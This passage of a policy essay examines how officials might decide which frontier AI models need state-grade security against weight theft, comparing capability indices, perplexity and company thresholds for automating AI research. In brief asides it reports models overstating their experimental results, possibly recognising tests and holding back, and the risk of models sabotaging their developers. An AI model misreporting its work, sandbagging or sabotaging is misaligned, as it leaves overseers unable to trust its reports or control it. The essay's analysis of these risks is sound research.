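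The absence of a pass could understate how much of the work AI can do. Hong and colleagues removed a simple chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably on the first try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step. If testers remove the tasks that models have mastered, the pass rate will stay low however much of the work AI takes over. A security trigger therefore needs a fixed list of tasks, including some that models can already do.

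The choice of tasks also affects which model scores highest. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, describe a test of 206 tasks in 11 fields where they expect the best models to be most valuable, including chip design, materials science and finance. They deliberately left out industries such as government and real estate, and criticized tests that choose fields by their share of GDP. GPT-6.2 Astra came first, ahead of Fable 5.2, even though it was weak at software engineering.

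GDPx's choice makes some sense for an official worried about a foreign state, because a rival would gain more from a good chip designer than from a good estate agent. But the test also covers cybersecurity and biology, which a hazard threshold should already cover. The official would have to leave those fields out of the score to learn whether general usefulness alone justified SL4.

### The length of tasks

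METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task it can complete half the time. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person takes. METR's researchers time people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, have the model attempt the same tasks, and fit a curve to the results. A model with an eight-hour horizon has a 50% chance of completing a task that takes a person eight hours, however long the model takes.

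In March 2025, METR estimated a time horizon of about 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and found that the best models' horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In February 2026, it estimated a horizon of about 14.5 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. By the end of 2026, the best models often completed software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

A rule such as "SL4 once a model can do a week's work" is easy to explain, but it leaves out the required success rate. METR found that the tasks models could complete with 80 percent success were about a fifth as long as those they could complete with 50 percent success. At one doubling every seven months, a fivefold increase in task length takes about 16 months. Two officials who both set the threshold at a week's work could therefore order SL4 more than a year apart if one required 50 percent success and the other 80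 percent.

The estimates also become less certain as models improve, because testers have few tasks that take people days, which they need for stronger models. METR's range for Opus 4.6 ran from 6 to 98 hours. That range includes a 40-hour working week, so it was unclear from the result whether the model had reached that threshold. Because most of the tasks are in software, a long time horizon is weak evidence of a model's value in other work, such as shipbuilding.

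### The perplexity proposal

In November 2026 OpenAI's leaders proposed tracking models by how well they predict text. Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that developers should use perplexity, a measure of this ability, to compare their models and set shared safety standards. He published OpenAI's own measurements even though they help its competitors.

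To measure perplexity, a developer gives a model text it has not trained on and records the probability it assigns to each token that actually comes next. The loss is the average of −ln(probability), and perplexity is e^loss. A lower perplexity means the model predicts the text better. If a model always gives the correct token a probability of one quarter, its perplexity is 4, the same as for a choice among four equally likely tokens.

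Eight days later, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Greg Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that they called perplexity the "closest approximation of model IQ", but did not say where the first limit should be or who would check compliance. Their aim was to keep people in control of AI, not to prevent theft, but perplexity could also be used to trigger a security requirement.

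A clear advantage of perplexity over training compute is that a more efficient training method wouldn't exempt a model from protection. Such a method reduces the compute a company needs, but the model still predicts text just as well. Perplexity is also available early. Kaplan, in his reply for Anthropic, calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, so an official could order protection before the company starts reinforcement learning.

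Comparing models from different companies is harder. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that perplexity scores depend on the training data and on how a model divides text into tokens. Suppose one model treats a word as a single token and gives it a probability of 1/16, while another splits the word in two and gives each half a probability of 1/4. Both give the whole word a probability of 1/16, but the perplexity is 16 for the first model and 4 for the second. A regulator could fix this by measuring loss per character on one secret set of texts.

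Kaplan's main objection would remain. Loss measures pretraining, and much of the recent progress has come from reinforcement learning. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, gives the figures that Kaplan used, with ability on Anthropic's own version of the ECI:

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Ability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
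| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher on capability. Kaplan concludes that loss gives "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound".

He also objected that a company could, at almost no cost, change its training to make the loss look worse without weakening the model, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on his article. He added that a limit on pretraining could push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of AI acting against its developers' intentions. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, adds from the same article that companies held back by a limit could use the time to find better ways to train.

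In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated how much improvement a fixed perplexity limit would miss. Among open reasoning models with the same perplexity, ECI scores rose about half as fast (range 35 to 75 percent) as among the best open models overall. Ivanov was unsure whether this holds for closed models. If it does, and the best score keeps rising 14 points a year, models exactly at the limit will gain about 7 points a year.

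These objections are stronger against a speed limit than against a security trigger. A lower bound on ability is enough to order protection, because a model with a very low loss is almost certainly capable. But a model with a higher loss may be capable too, so an official would still have to test it after training before exempting it. Kaplan also wants to add a score for the finished model, such as the ECI, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI speeds up AI research. He wants independent auditors inside the companies to check the results.

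### Whether a threshold needs a natural break

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan would object to all of these triggers. In "AGI is not a milestone" they contrast AGI with the atomic bomb, whose first test was unmistakable and changed relations between states almost at once. They argue that no comparable event will mark the arrival of AGI, because a model has little effect on the day it is finished and its economic impact spreads slowly. A company's announcement that it has built AGI would therefore give a policymaker nothing to act on. They note that some people called OpenAI's o3 AGI in April 2025, and no sudden change followed.

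They also separate capability from power. What an AI system can do to the world depends on its abilities and on the access and resources people give it. For a stolen model, the most important resource is chips.

This is a good argument against waiting for a clear sign that AGI has arrived, but a threshold can be useful even if the danger doesn't change suddenly at that point. In 2010 Congress required stricter supervision of American banks with at least $50 billion in assets, and in 2018 it raised the automatic cutoff to $250 billion. No bank becomes dangerous just by reaching either figure, but the cutoffs let regulators concentrate on a few large banks and let the banks know which rules apply to them. A badly placed cutoff can do harm, though. Silicon Valley Bank had about $209 billion in assets shortly before it collapsed in 2023, which put it below the raised cutoff.

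Small errors in setting the line matter much less when a model's value rises gradually with its ability than when it jumps, though large errors are expensive in both cases. Suppose state-grade security costs $5 billion and lowers the chance of theft by 10 percentage points. It is worth buying if a theft would cost the country more than $50 billion. If officials protect a model whose theft would cost $45 billion, they waste only half a billion dollars. But if the cost of theft jumped from $10 billion to $500 billion at some level of ability, officials who set the line slightly too high would lose $45 billion on average, which is the $50 billion in expected theft losses they could have prevented minus the $5 billion they saved on security.

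Kapoor and Narayanan's point about slow impact is harder to answer. If a rival needs a decade to put a model to use, and its own models will be as good in eight months, it gains little from the theft. The reply has to rest on uses that don't require the whole economy to adapt, such as intelligence analysis and weapons design. Tests of freelance work are weak evidence of a model's ability in these areas, so an official who accepts this reply should test that ability directly.

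### Three verdicts on one model

Whether Claude Fable 5.2 would need SL4 security depends heavily on the choice of test. The rules in this table are invented, but each is a plausible reading of "hold a near-AGI model at SL4".

| Measure | Result | Possible rule | Security level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 174 | SL4 above 169, the previous record | SL4 |
| Remote Labor Index | 41.3% of projects | SL4 from 50% of projects | SL3 |
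| Epoch AI's own work | No task up to employee standard | SL4 once a model can take over half the tasks | SL3 |

Fable 5.2 is past the first rule's threshold by about four months of progress. It is nine points short of the second rule's threshold, but one more release might be enough, since its score is nearly twice that of GPT-6 Astra. It hasn't started to qualify under the third rule. Officials applying different rules could therefore agree on every fact about the model and still disagree about whether to defend it against foreign intelligence services.

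Some of the disagreement comes from the cutoffs. If the second rule required 40 percent of projects and the third required 80 percent of Epoch AI's standards, all three would put Fable 5.2 at SL4. The rest comes from what each test measures. The ECI compares models with each other, the Remote Labor Index counts finished jobs that a client could use, and Epoch AI's trial tests whether a model could replace one of its employees.

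A stolen model can be useful even if it can't replace an employee. A state that stole Fable 5.2 would have its own engineers to catch the mistakes, and work that meets 82 percent of a professional standard could save them a lot of time. Tests that count only complete success therefore understate the model's value to a rival with skilled people, and a trigger based on them may come too late.

A regulator could measure this by having professionals do the same projects with and without the model, and comparing the time, cost and quality. The regulator could then order SL4 for any model that cuts the cost by, say, half across most of the fields that matter to a rival. Two officials using the same projects and method should get nearly the same result. The regulator would still have to choose the threshold, but the test would measure what a thief gains more directly than a score on a definition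 of AGI does.

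## Using automation of AI research as the trigger

A regulator could spend months measuring how much a model helps with chip design, intelligence analysis, logistics and dozens of other kinds of work. Many people who argue from general advantage care most about AI research, because a state can use a model that is good at it to build models that are good at the rest.

Aschenbrenner's worst case was the theft of an automated AI researcher, because the thief's research would stay faster even after the stolen weights went out of date. Amodei used the same reasoning when he suggested that a country might turn a temporary lead into a lasting one. The thief would need many chips for experiments, so such a model would help China much more than North Korea.

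The automation of AI research is also easy to observe, at least for AI companies. A model's economic value shows up only after businesses adopt it, but an AI company can give its own researchers the newest model before anyone else has it, so it should be the first to know if the model can do their jobs. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all include the ability to automate AI research in their safety policies.

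### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the company's voluntary plan for managing catastrophic risks. Version 3.4, in effect since July 8, has a threshold called "Automated R&D in key domains". A model reaches it by automating or dramatically speeding up the work of large, first-rate research teams in fields where rapid progress could threaten international security or upset the balance of power. Anthropic's examples are energy, robotics, weapons development and AI.

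For now the company tests only for AI research, which it considers easier to assess and better suited to current models. It also expects that faster AI research could quickly bring on the other dangers. It will treat the threshold as met if it determines that either of these is true:

- **Substitution:** its models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers, at no more than five times the cost.
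- **Acceleration:** AI capabilities are improving, or Anthropic expects them to improve, at twice the pace it would otherwise expect and twice the fastest sustained pace it saw before AI contributed much. Automation must plausibly account for much of the change, and the trend must look likely to speed up further.

Anthropic means twice the progress, which is much harder to achieve than twice the productivity. In its example, a company normally triples both its computing power and its efficiency in a year, a ninefold gain. Doubling the pace would mean two such years of progress in one, an 81-fold gain. A company with a fixed supply of chips would need about 3.5 times as much research labor to double its pace, according to the formula Tadepalli uses for progress in AI software.

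A developer past this threshold should be able to argue convincingly that stealing its weights would not make a catastrophe significantly more likely, even if a leading state backed the thief. Anthropic thinks this would probably require roughly SL4 security. It recommends that level for the whole industry but does not promise to reach it alone. Anthropic itself plans to fund ambitious security research and to log and analyze all critical AI development work.

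The first version of the policy, from 2023, was stricter. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that Anthropic had committed to pause development if it couldn't put adequate protections in place in time. Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026, arguing that if only careful companies paused, the least careful ones would set the pace. It still promises to delay a model that crosses the threshold if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, or if every competitor that will soon have one has strong protections and Anthropic's own are weaker.

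### Why the wording keeps changing

Until February 2026, Anthropic had two thresholds for AI research. A model reached the lower one if it could do all the work of an entry-level researcher, and the higher one if it could dramatically speed up AI progress. On February 10, Anthropic (2026) announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the lower threshold, but added that ruling out that a model had reached it was becoming harder and took more subjective judgment than the company would like. Two weeks later Anthropic rewrote its policy, and the current version has no entry-level threshold. A separate threshold now covers the danger that models might sabotage the company's work.

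Anthropic also changed how it handles doubt. In an earlier version, it promised to act as though a model had crossed a threshold unless it could show that the model was sufficiently below it. The current AI research threshold is met only if Anthropic determines that a model has reached it, so unclear evidence no longer has to lead to stronger protection.

Anthropic revised the threshold again in April and July. The July change addressed a hypothetical case in which other sources of progress were running out and AI research would have slowed to half its usual pace, but AI tools kept it at the old pace. Anthropic decided that this doubling would not cross the threshold, because research would not have accelerated overall and the company wants to detect the start of runaway self-improvement. It conceded that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

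That decision makes sense for detecting runaway progress, but not for deciding which models to protect from theft. A rival that stole the model could use it to greatly speed up its own research, whatever the trend at Anthropic. A security trigger should therefore compare research with and without the model, a comparison Anthropic decided was not enough.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels for AI self-improvement. A model is "High" if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. It is "Critical" if it can fully automate AI research. OpenAI would conclude this if an AI agent surpassed human research scientists, or if OpenAI made advances as large as the one from o1 to o3 in a fifth of the time they would have taken in 2024 and kept this up for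 several months.

A High model needs security that meets OpenAI's "High" standard. OpenAI had not yet decided what security would be enough for a Critical model, and committed to halting development until it had. The framework may soon change. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting it, and in late September OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was still working out how to codify its newer practices.

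The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* also separates speeding up AI research from automating it, and links each to a RAND security level.

| Company and level | Ability | Security for the weights | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Automated R&D | Replaces all its researchers at up to five times the cost, or doubles the pace of AI progress | Roughly SL4, recommended but not promised | Chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy |
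| OpenAI, High | Equals a good engineering assistant for every researcher | OpenAI's "High" standard | Company leaders, advised by an internal safety group |
| OpenAI, Critical | Fully automates AI research, or makes progress five times as fast | Not specified in 2025; development halts until it is | Company leaders, advised by an internal safety group |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration | Has substantially sped up AI progress | Roughly SL3 | Internal governance bodies |
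| Google DeepMind, automation | Does the work of any Google team that improves AI, at similar cost | Roughly SL4 | Internal governance bodies |

These definitions are more precise than "near-AGI", but they set different thresholds. If automation tripled a company's rate of progress, the company would be past Anthropic's threshold but short of the pace that OpenAI calls Critical. The security levels also look too low for the threat. A state that understood the value of an automated AI researcher would probably make stealing it a top priority, and only SL5 is meant to stop such operations.

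### What models can do so far

The most direct way to measure this ability is to give a model a research problem and compare its answer with a good human one. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen, and spent thousands of dollars on their experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent. Both models also overstated their results in their write-ups.

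Epoch AI then tried two newer models, which did better but still didn't fully solve the problem. Their training data already included the human method, so their results are weaker evidence of whether they could have invented it. A regulator would face this difficulty repeatedly, because a test based on a published discovery stops working once new models have been trained on descriptions of it. The regulator would need unpublished discoveries, and many of those belong to the companies it regulates.

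*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) avoided the problem by using two research questions whose human answers were still unpublished. AI agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who originally worked on the questions rejected both results. Hong found similar weaknesses in Epoch AI's November trial of its own work. The models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to identify the important findings.

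These experiments are small and models are improving quickly, but their results are consistent. Models were much better at carrying out research than at deciding what to try or what the results meant. That falls well short of Anthropic's substitution test, but a thief may not need a model that can replace a researcher. China has plenty of scientists who can choose the questions and reject bad answers, so models that do the engineering around the clock could speed up their work considerably. OpenAI's High level, which describes an assistant, is therefore closer to what China would gain from a current model than any of the thresholds for full automation are.

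Tests can also understate what a model can do. OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on a model's abilities, because users keep finding ways to get more out of it. A model might also recognize a test and hold back. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested than GPT-6 Astra did. This makes a low score less reassuring, though it doesn't show that the model held back.

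### The first model to reach OpenAI's High level

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) reports that none of the three models it describes reached High for self-improvement. GPT-6.2 Astra reached High four months later. OpenAI called it the first such model that it had deployed externally, which leaves open whether an unreleased model did so earlier. Mowshowitz praised the company for admitting Astra's rating rather than dodging the question.

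GPT-6.2 Astra's High rating for self-improvement did not raise the standard of security that its weights needed, however. Under the 2025 framework, that rating requires the same security as a High rating for biological and chemical weapons, which OpenAI had already given GPT-5.6 in July. Astra was also rated Critical for cybersecurity, a higher level than High, and so was GPT-6.2 Sol, which fell short of High for self-improvement. For both models, a hazard threshold required stronger protection than their ability to do AI research did.

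### Measuring the speed-up inside a company

Tests on set problems can't measure how much faster a whole laboratory works with its best model. That requires comparing the laboratory's actual progress with the progress it would have made without the model, which no one can observe.

Computing power is the main complication. Tadepalli argues that growth in research computing explains much of Anthropic's recent acceleration. In his formula, a company that quadruples its research computing makes software progress 87 percent faster with no increase in labor. Anthropic's total spending on computing has been growing about fourfold a year. If research gets a steady share of that spending and prices don't change, more chips alone could almost double the pace of progress. Anthropic would then have to judge how much of any further gain came from automation, and its own staff might disagree in good faith.

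An experiment would give better evidence. A company could let some research teams use its newest model, restrict similar teams to an older one, and compare how much each group gets done. If the first group did twice as much with the same chips, Tadepalli's formula implies that giving the model to everyone would speed up software progress by about 46 percent. A regulator could check the design and repeat the calculation. But the company would have to keep some of its researchers from using its best tool for weeks, which few companies would do voluntarily while racing competitors.

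### A forecast for 2027

*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), published in November by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, sharply shortened the group's forecasts. All of its forecasters now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Before the update, even the forecaster who expected it soonest gave only even odds that it would arrive before 2029. The forecasters now also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

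Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one laboratory. The forecast is therefore sensitive to the attribution problem. If chips caused more of that laboratory's progress than they think, automation has further to go. The experiments by Epoch AI and by Kirgis and colleagues tested models available in 2026, so they don't refute a forecast about 2027. They do show that models would mainly have to get better at choosing ideas and judging results.

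An official doesn't have to accept the group's odds to act. Because the security takes years to build, even a one in four chance of an automated researcher by the end of 2027 would be a reason to start preparing it.

### Who would notice, and when

Anthropic and OpenAI would rely heavily on observing their own progress, and some of the signs would come late. One of OpenAI's signs of a Critical model is progress at five times the 2024 pace for "several months". If that means three months, OpenAI would have made 15 months' worth of progress at the 2024 pace before it could confirm the sign. The model responsible would have existed from the start, so a thief could have copied it on the first day.

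An outsider would have even more trouble. If progress on the Epoch Capabilities Index became twice as fast, the best score would take about two and a half months to get three points ahead of the old trend. Recalculation alone once moved GPT-6 Astra's score by three points. The index also covers only models that someone outside the company can test, and a company may use a model internally for months before releasing it.

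Companies could fix part of this by acting earlier. OpenAI promises to start work on safeguards when a model looks likely to cross a threshold, and Anthropic can act on expected progress. Anthropic also suggests that earlier or more measurable thresholds with milder requirements might be useful. An official could follow that suggestion by ordering SL4 preparations once a model reaches something like OpenAI's High level, and full protection well before it can replace a research team.

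It is harder to fix the problem that companies judge their own models. A company that declares its model an automated researcher may have to slow down and spend heavily on security, and it may attract political attention. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve the risk assessments. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, must also approve if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the risks that competitors already create.

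Anthropic's provision for outside review is partly circular. It guarantees a full external review when a heavily redacted risk report covers a model past the AI research threshold, but Anthropic decides whether the model is past it. If Anthropic wrongly decides that it isn't, the guarantee doesn't apply. The trust can still request a review, which helps, but a public regulator would want the right to examine research logs, computing records and internal experiments before Anthropic decided.

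### General advantage or one skill

This trigger selects models by one skill. It would require SL4 for a model that could do only AI research, while a model that could staff a rival's factories and army but couldn't do AI research would stay at SL3.

The companies have different reasons for using this trigger. Anthropic's concern about the balance of power is an argument from general advantage, and AI research is the part of that advantage it can currently measure. OpenAI's reason is closer to concern about a hazard, since it worries that capabilities and risks, including the risk of losing control of the AI, could emerge faster than it can oversee them. OpenAI tracks only dangers that could kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and whose harm is immediate or impossible to remedy. A rival's steady gain in wealth would be hard to fit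 into those criteria.

When Anthropic narrowed one of its security standards in May 2025, it explained that the dangers at its entry-level research threshold generally involved models sabotaging the company from within and didn't depend on stolen weights. Stronger security against theft would do little to prevent such sabotage, so a company's decision to track a model's ability to automate AI research is not by itself evidence that the weights need state-grade security.

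The argument for state-grade security has to rest on what a thief could do with an automated researcher, and it is strong when the thief is a rival with many chips. An official can defend the trigger on that ground without defining AGI, but she can't also use the trigger as proof that a model is strategic because of its overall usefulness. If she also wants to protect models for their overall usefulness, she could start with energy, robotics and weapons development, the other fields that Anthropic names but does not yet test. A model that sped up missile design would then qualify even if it had never improved its own training code.

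## Setting security requirements and allowing for the time they take

A trigger only identifies a model that needs protection. To turn the trigger into a requirement, an official has to choose a security level, list measures that an inspector can check, and require them early enough for the company to put them in place before the model exists.

### What each level requires

For its 2024 report, RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and compiled 38 ways to steal a model's weights. They include cracking passwords, planting an employee, tapping a cable and sending in soldiers. Some are cheap, such as using a $180 USB cable that can give an attacker full remote control of a device.

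RAND then asked the experts how likely five classes of attacker, from amateurs to the best-resourced state operations, were to succeed with each method against an ordinary technology company. It generally put a security measure in the lowest level whose attackers could realistically use the method it blocks. Eight methods are probably feasible only for the two strongest classes, so a company can be well protected against criminals without having considered those methods.

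| Level | Examples of what RAND's benchmark adds | Independent layers of security |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Multifactor login, access controls, standard commercial security products | Not specified |
| SL2 | Weights stored only on servers, logs of sensitive access, outside security tests | Not specified |
| SL3 | Narrow interfaces that make copying hard, a program to detect disloyal staff | Two |
| SL4 | Isolated storage, hardware limits on how fast data can leave, chips that protect the weights while in use | Four |
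| SL5 | A completely isolated network, verified hardware, supervision of everyone who enters | Eight |

Each security level includes all the requirements of the levels below it. Strength in one area doesn't make up for weakness in another, because a thief needs only one way in. A company with excellent software security can still have its weights stolen if someone has left a copy on a poorly guarded server.

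The SL4 hardware limit on how fast data can leave the machines can protect a model even after an attacker gets in. A limit of 100 kilobytes a second, for example, would allow about 25,000 tokens of text a second, enough for 500 conversations at 50 tokens a second each. A thief who took over the whole connection would need 324 days to copy a 2.8-terabyte model, and by then a rival six to nine months behind would probably have one just as good. However, compressing the weights would shorten the theft, and a company with millions of customers would need a much higher limit. RAND's experts argued heatedly about this measure. Some thought it extremely useful and compatible with normal business, while others thought it ineffective and very disruptive.

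They disagreed even more about what it takes to stop a state. Some thought the SL3 measures would keep out every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a state's top-priority operation. An official who orders SL4 therefore has to deal with a second vague term, besides "near-AGI". RAND defines the level by the attackers it stops, which an inspector can't observe. An inspector can check for the measures RAND lists, but RAND offers its lists as guidance, not as a compliance standard. A workable rule would have to specify the measures and also require skilled testers to keep trying to get around them.

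Even a company that meets SL4 may eventually have its weights stolen. If it faces ten standard state operations a year and has a 95 percent chance of stopping each one, independently of the others, there is a 40 percent chance that at least one succeeds that year.

### What SL5 would add

The SL5 Task Force brings together people from AI companies, chip suppliers, data center operators and government. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the group aims to make SL5 possible for American AI companies in the coming years, so that they can switch it on within three to six months of deciding to.

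*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, March 2026) is the group's first draft standard. It covers the measures that take longest, because companies have to start on those now if SL5 is to be possible by 2028 or 2029. The standard assumes an attack by the equivalent of 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, who work on it for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. That budget is about 2 percent of what OpenAI committed to spend on computing in 2026, so a major power that badly wanted a frontier model could afford it.

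Under the draft, a company would develop and train its most valuable models on a network with no outside connections. Within that network, the weights would stay in smaller enclaves that run only tested and approved code. Shielded rooms would keep electronic signals from leaking out. Each enclave would have to fit in one facility, and large transfers between enclaves would have to travel on encrypted drives, which may make it impractical to train one model at several sites.

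The company would also have to control its hardware supply by checking suppliers and their subcontractors and testing equipment for tampering. It would need AI chips that protect a model even when an attacker controls the rest of the computer. Current chips don't fully do this. Manufacturers have to design such features into a chip before production, so the company would have to ask for them before it places its order.

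Staff would need vetting too. Every job would get one of five sensitivity ratings, and only people cleared for the highest could enter the secure areas without an escort, and only in groups of at least two. Thiergart and colleagues aren't sure that a private company can vet people well enough without the government's help. But in *Security*, a talk on protecting data centers, Thiergart (2025) called the US clearance process too slow for the AI industry and noted that a very large share of the industry's technical staff are not American citizens.

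The isolated network creates a problem for the argument from general advantage, because a model on it can't serve customers over the internet. If a model is strategic because millions of businesses could use it, ordering SL5 would keep it from them as well as from the rival. The draft covers only development, training and internal use, and RAND thought companies would need more research before they could sell access to a model at SL5. With present designs, SL5 best suits a model that a company keeps for its own research, and Thiergart and colleagues have in mind a company close to fully automating AI research. A company can guard its weights and still sell access at SL4, but nobody has yet shown how to do both at SL5.

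### Guarding methods as well as models

Unpublished training methods are harder to protect than weights, which are a file that a company can keep in one place. The methods exist in code, documents, chat messages and researchers' heads, and a thief may need only a conversation to learn one.

RAND has extended its framework to cover algorithmic insights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) lists 44 ways to steal a method and defines five "insight security levels", matched to the same five classes of attacker. The experts consulted for the paper considered human weaknesses highly exploitable at every level, including by amateurs. For example, an employee can reveal a secret by saying too much at a conference, which a firewall would not prevent.

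The main defense is to divide up knowledge so that few people know a whole method. The first two levels are ordinary good practice and cost little. The third adds formal rules for classifying data and a program to guard against disloyal staff. The top two could require isolated offices, government-standard vetting, and limits on researchers' travel and communication. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect security to conflict with productivity more here than it does for weights, because the restrictions affect everyone's daily work.

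A security requirement should therefore specify separate levels for a model's weights and for the methods used to make it. In one example from the framework, a company protects its weights at level 4 and its methods at only level 2 because it thinks spies are more likely to target the weights. Protecting the methods more than the weights is harder to justify, since the framework treats protection for methods as something added once the weights are adequately protected, and stolen weights can reveal some of the methods.

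### Where the companies stood in December 2026

On December 4, 2026, the Financial Times reported that security reviews had placed both OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports*, 2026). Its sources for the rating were two people familiar with the matter (Faisal, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, 2026). Brianna Rosen, a former National Security Council official who has studied both companies' security, told the newspaper that neither was "even fully at Rand SL-3".

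Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to the company's internal systems. This is a fair objection to the exact rating, since many of the SL3 measures can't be seen from outside, but it does little to show that Anthropic was secure against foreign states. In a risk report that August, the company had described sophisticated insiders, and states using chains of previously unknown software flaws, as "out of scope" for its current safeguards. It added that no frontier developer was secure enough against them.

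In May 2025 Thiergart guessed that most leading companies were finishing SL2 and moving toward SL3, and that a few might have begun on SL4. Comparing her guess with the 2026 reviews suggests that the companies advanced by less than one level in a year and a half, but the comparison is rough because the methods differed. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index usually rises by about 20 points in that time.

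Anthropic could not obey an order to hold Claude Fable 5.2 at SL4 from tomorrow, because it could not build the missing defenses overnight. It could instead withdraw the model and delete the weights.

### How far ahead to set the trigger

To have protection ready in time, an official has to subtract the progress that companies will make while they build it:

trigger = level to protect − (points gained per year × years needed)

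The best score on the index has been rising by about 14 points a year. If state-grade security takes three years to put in place, the trigger has to be set 42 points below the level that officials want to protect.

Three years is a reasonable guess for how long it would take to reach SL5. Nevo wrote in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that the United States would be years from protecting AI systems against hostile states even if its security already depended on doing so, and proposed a national program of two to three years. The SL5 Task Force started in March 2025 with a target of 2028 or 2029. SL4 might take less time, though RAND's version also requires changes to hardware and possibly to data centers.

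The current record is 174, so if companies start work on SL5 now, it will be ready when the best models score about 216. Suppose officials require SL5 for every model that scores 190 or more. On the current trend, companies will reach that score in about 14 months, so work should have started when the best models reached 148, nearly two years ago. Even if companies start immediately, the best models will lack the required protection from early 2028 until late 2029.

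| Time needed | Points below the target, at 14 points a year | Points below the target, at 28 points a year |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 7 | 14 |
| 1 year | 14 | 28 |
| 3 years | 42 | 84 |

The last column matters because AI may speed up its own development. If the pace doubled just after the best model reached a trigger set 42 points below the target, companies would have 18 months to do three years of work.

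When a model reaches the early trigger, companies should start the slow work, such as commissioning chips and building facilities. They should not have to fully protect every such model, because it is still 42 points short of the level that worries officials and will be out of date by the time the facilities are finished. Companies would switch the protection on at a second trigger, 7 points below the target, if the Task Force is right that six months is enough.

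Using two triggers also makes measurement errors less harmful. An error of three points, the size of GPT-6 Astra's recalculation, equals about 11 weeks of progress. Starting a three-year project 11 weeks early or late makes little difference, but the same error would use up almost half of a six-month warning.

The early trigger should depend on the best score in the industry. If it depended on each company's own models, a new company could train its first model above the target without having reached the trigger earlier.

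Nevo argues that developing the tools for SL5 does not in itself slow AI research, because companies can go on working as before until someone decides to use them. But he expects full-scale SL5 facilities to cost tens of billions of dollars, and the country might never need them.

A company might also need state-grade security sooner than anyone can build it. The AI Futures Project forecasts that AI will be able to replace the best AI researchers in 2027. If that is right, a three-year security program that starts now will finish about two years late. The Institute for Security and Technology also thinks that, by default, automated AI research will probably arrive before SL5. RAND advises a company in a hurry to start the slowest measures from the higher levels while it is still completing the lower levels.

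### What slower research costs

Aschenbrenner argued that security measures that slow research by 10 percent could still be good for the country if every company adopted them. Whether he was right depends on how much of the country's lead a theft would destroy.

Suppose the United States is eight months ahead of China, and both would otherwise progress at the same speed. If American companies work 10 percent more slowly for a year, the lead shrinks by 1.2 months and stays that much smaller after they return to full speed. Averaged over the three years from the start of the slowdown, the lead is one month smaller than it would have been. The table compares this loss with the losses from different thefts that begin at the same time.

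| What China steals | Lead lost, averaged over three years | How much security must lower the chance of theft to justify the slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| One model that can't do AI research | 0.9 months | Not justified even if theft was certain |
| Every new model for a year | 3.6 months | 28 percentage points |
| An automated researcher that closes the gap for all three years | 8 months | 12.5 percentage points |

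Preventing the theft of a single ordinary model isn't worth a 10 percent slowdown, but preventing repeated thefts or the theft of an automated researcher could be. The calculation counts only the lead, so it leaves out the money companies would lose and the harm a thief could do with a model's dangerous skills.

The longer the slowdown lasts, the more of the lead is lost. Nearly seven years at 90 percent speed would erase the whole eight-month lead, even if nothing were stolen. This is a good reason to prepare SL5 early but put it into effect late.

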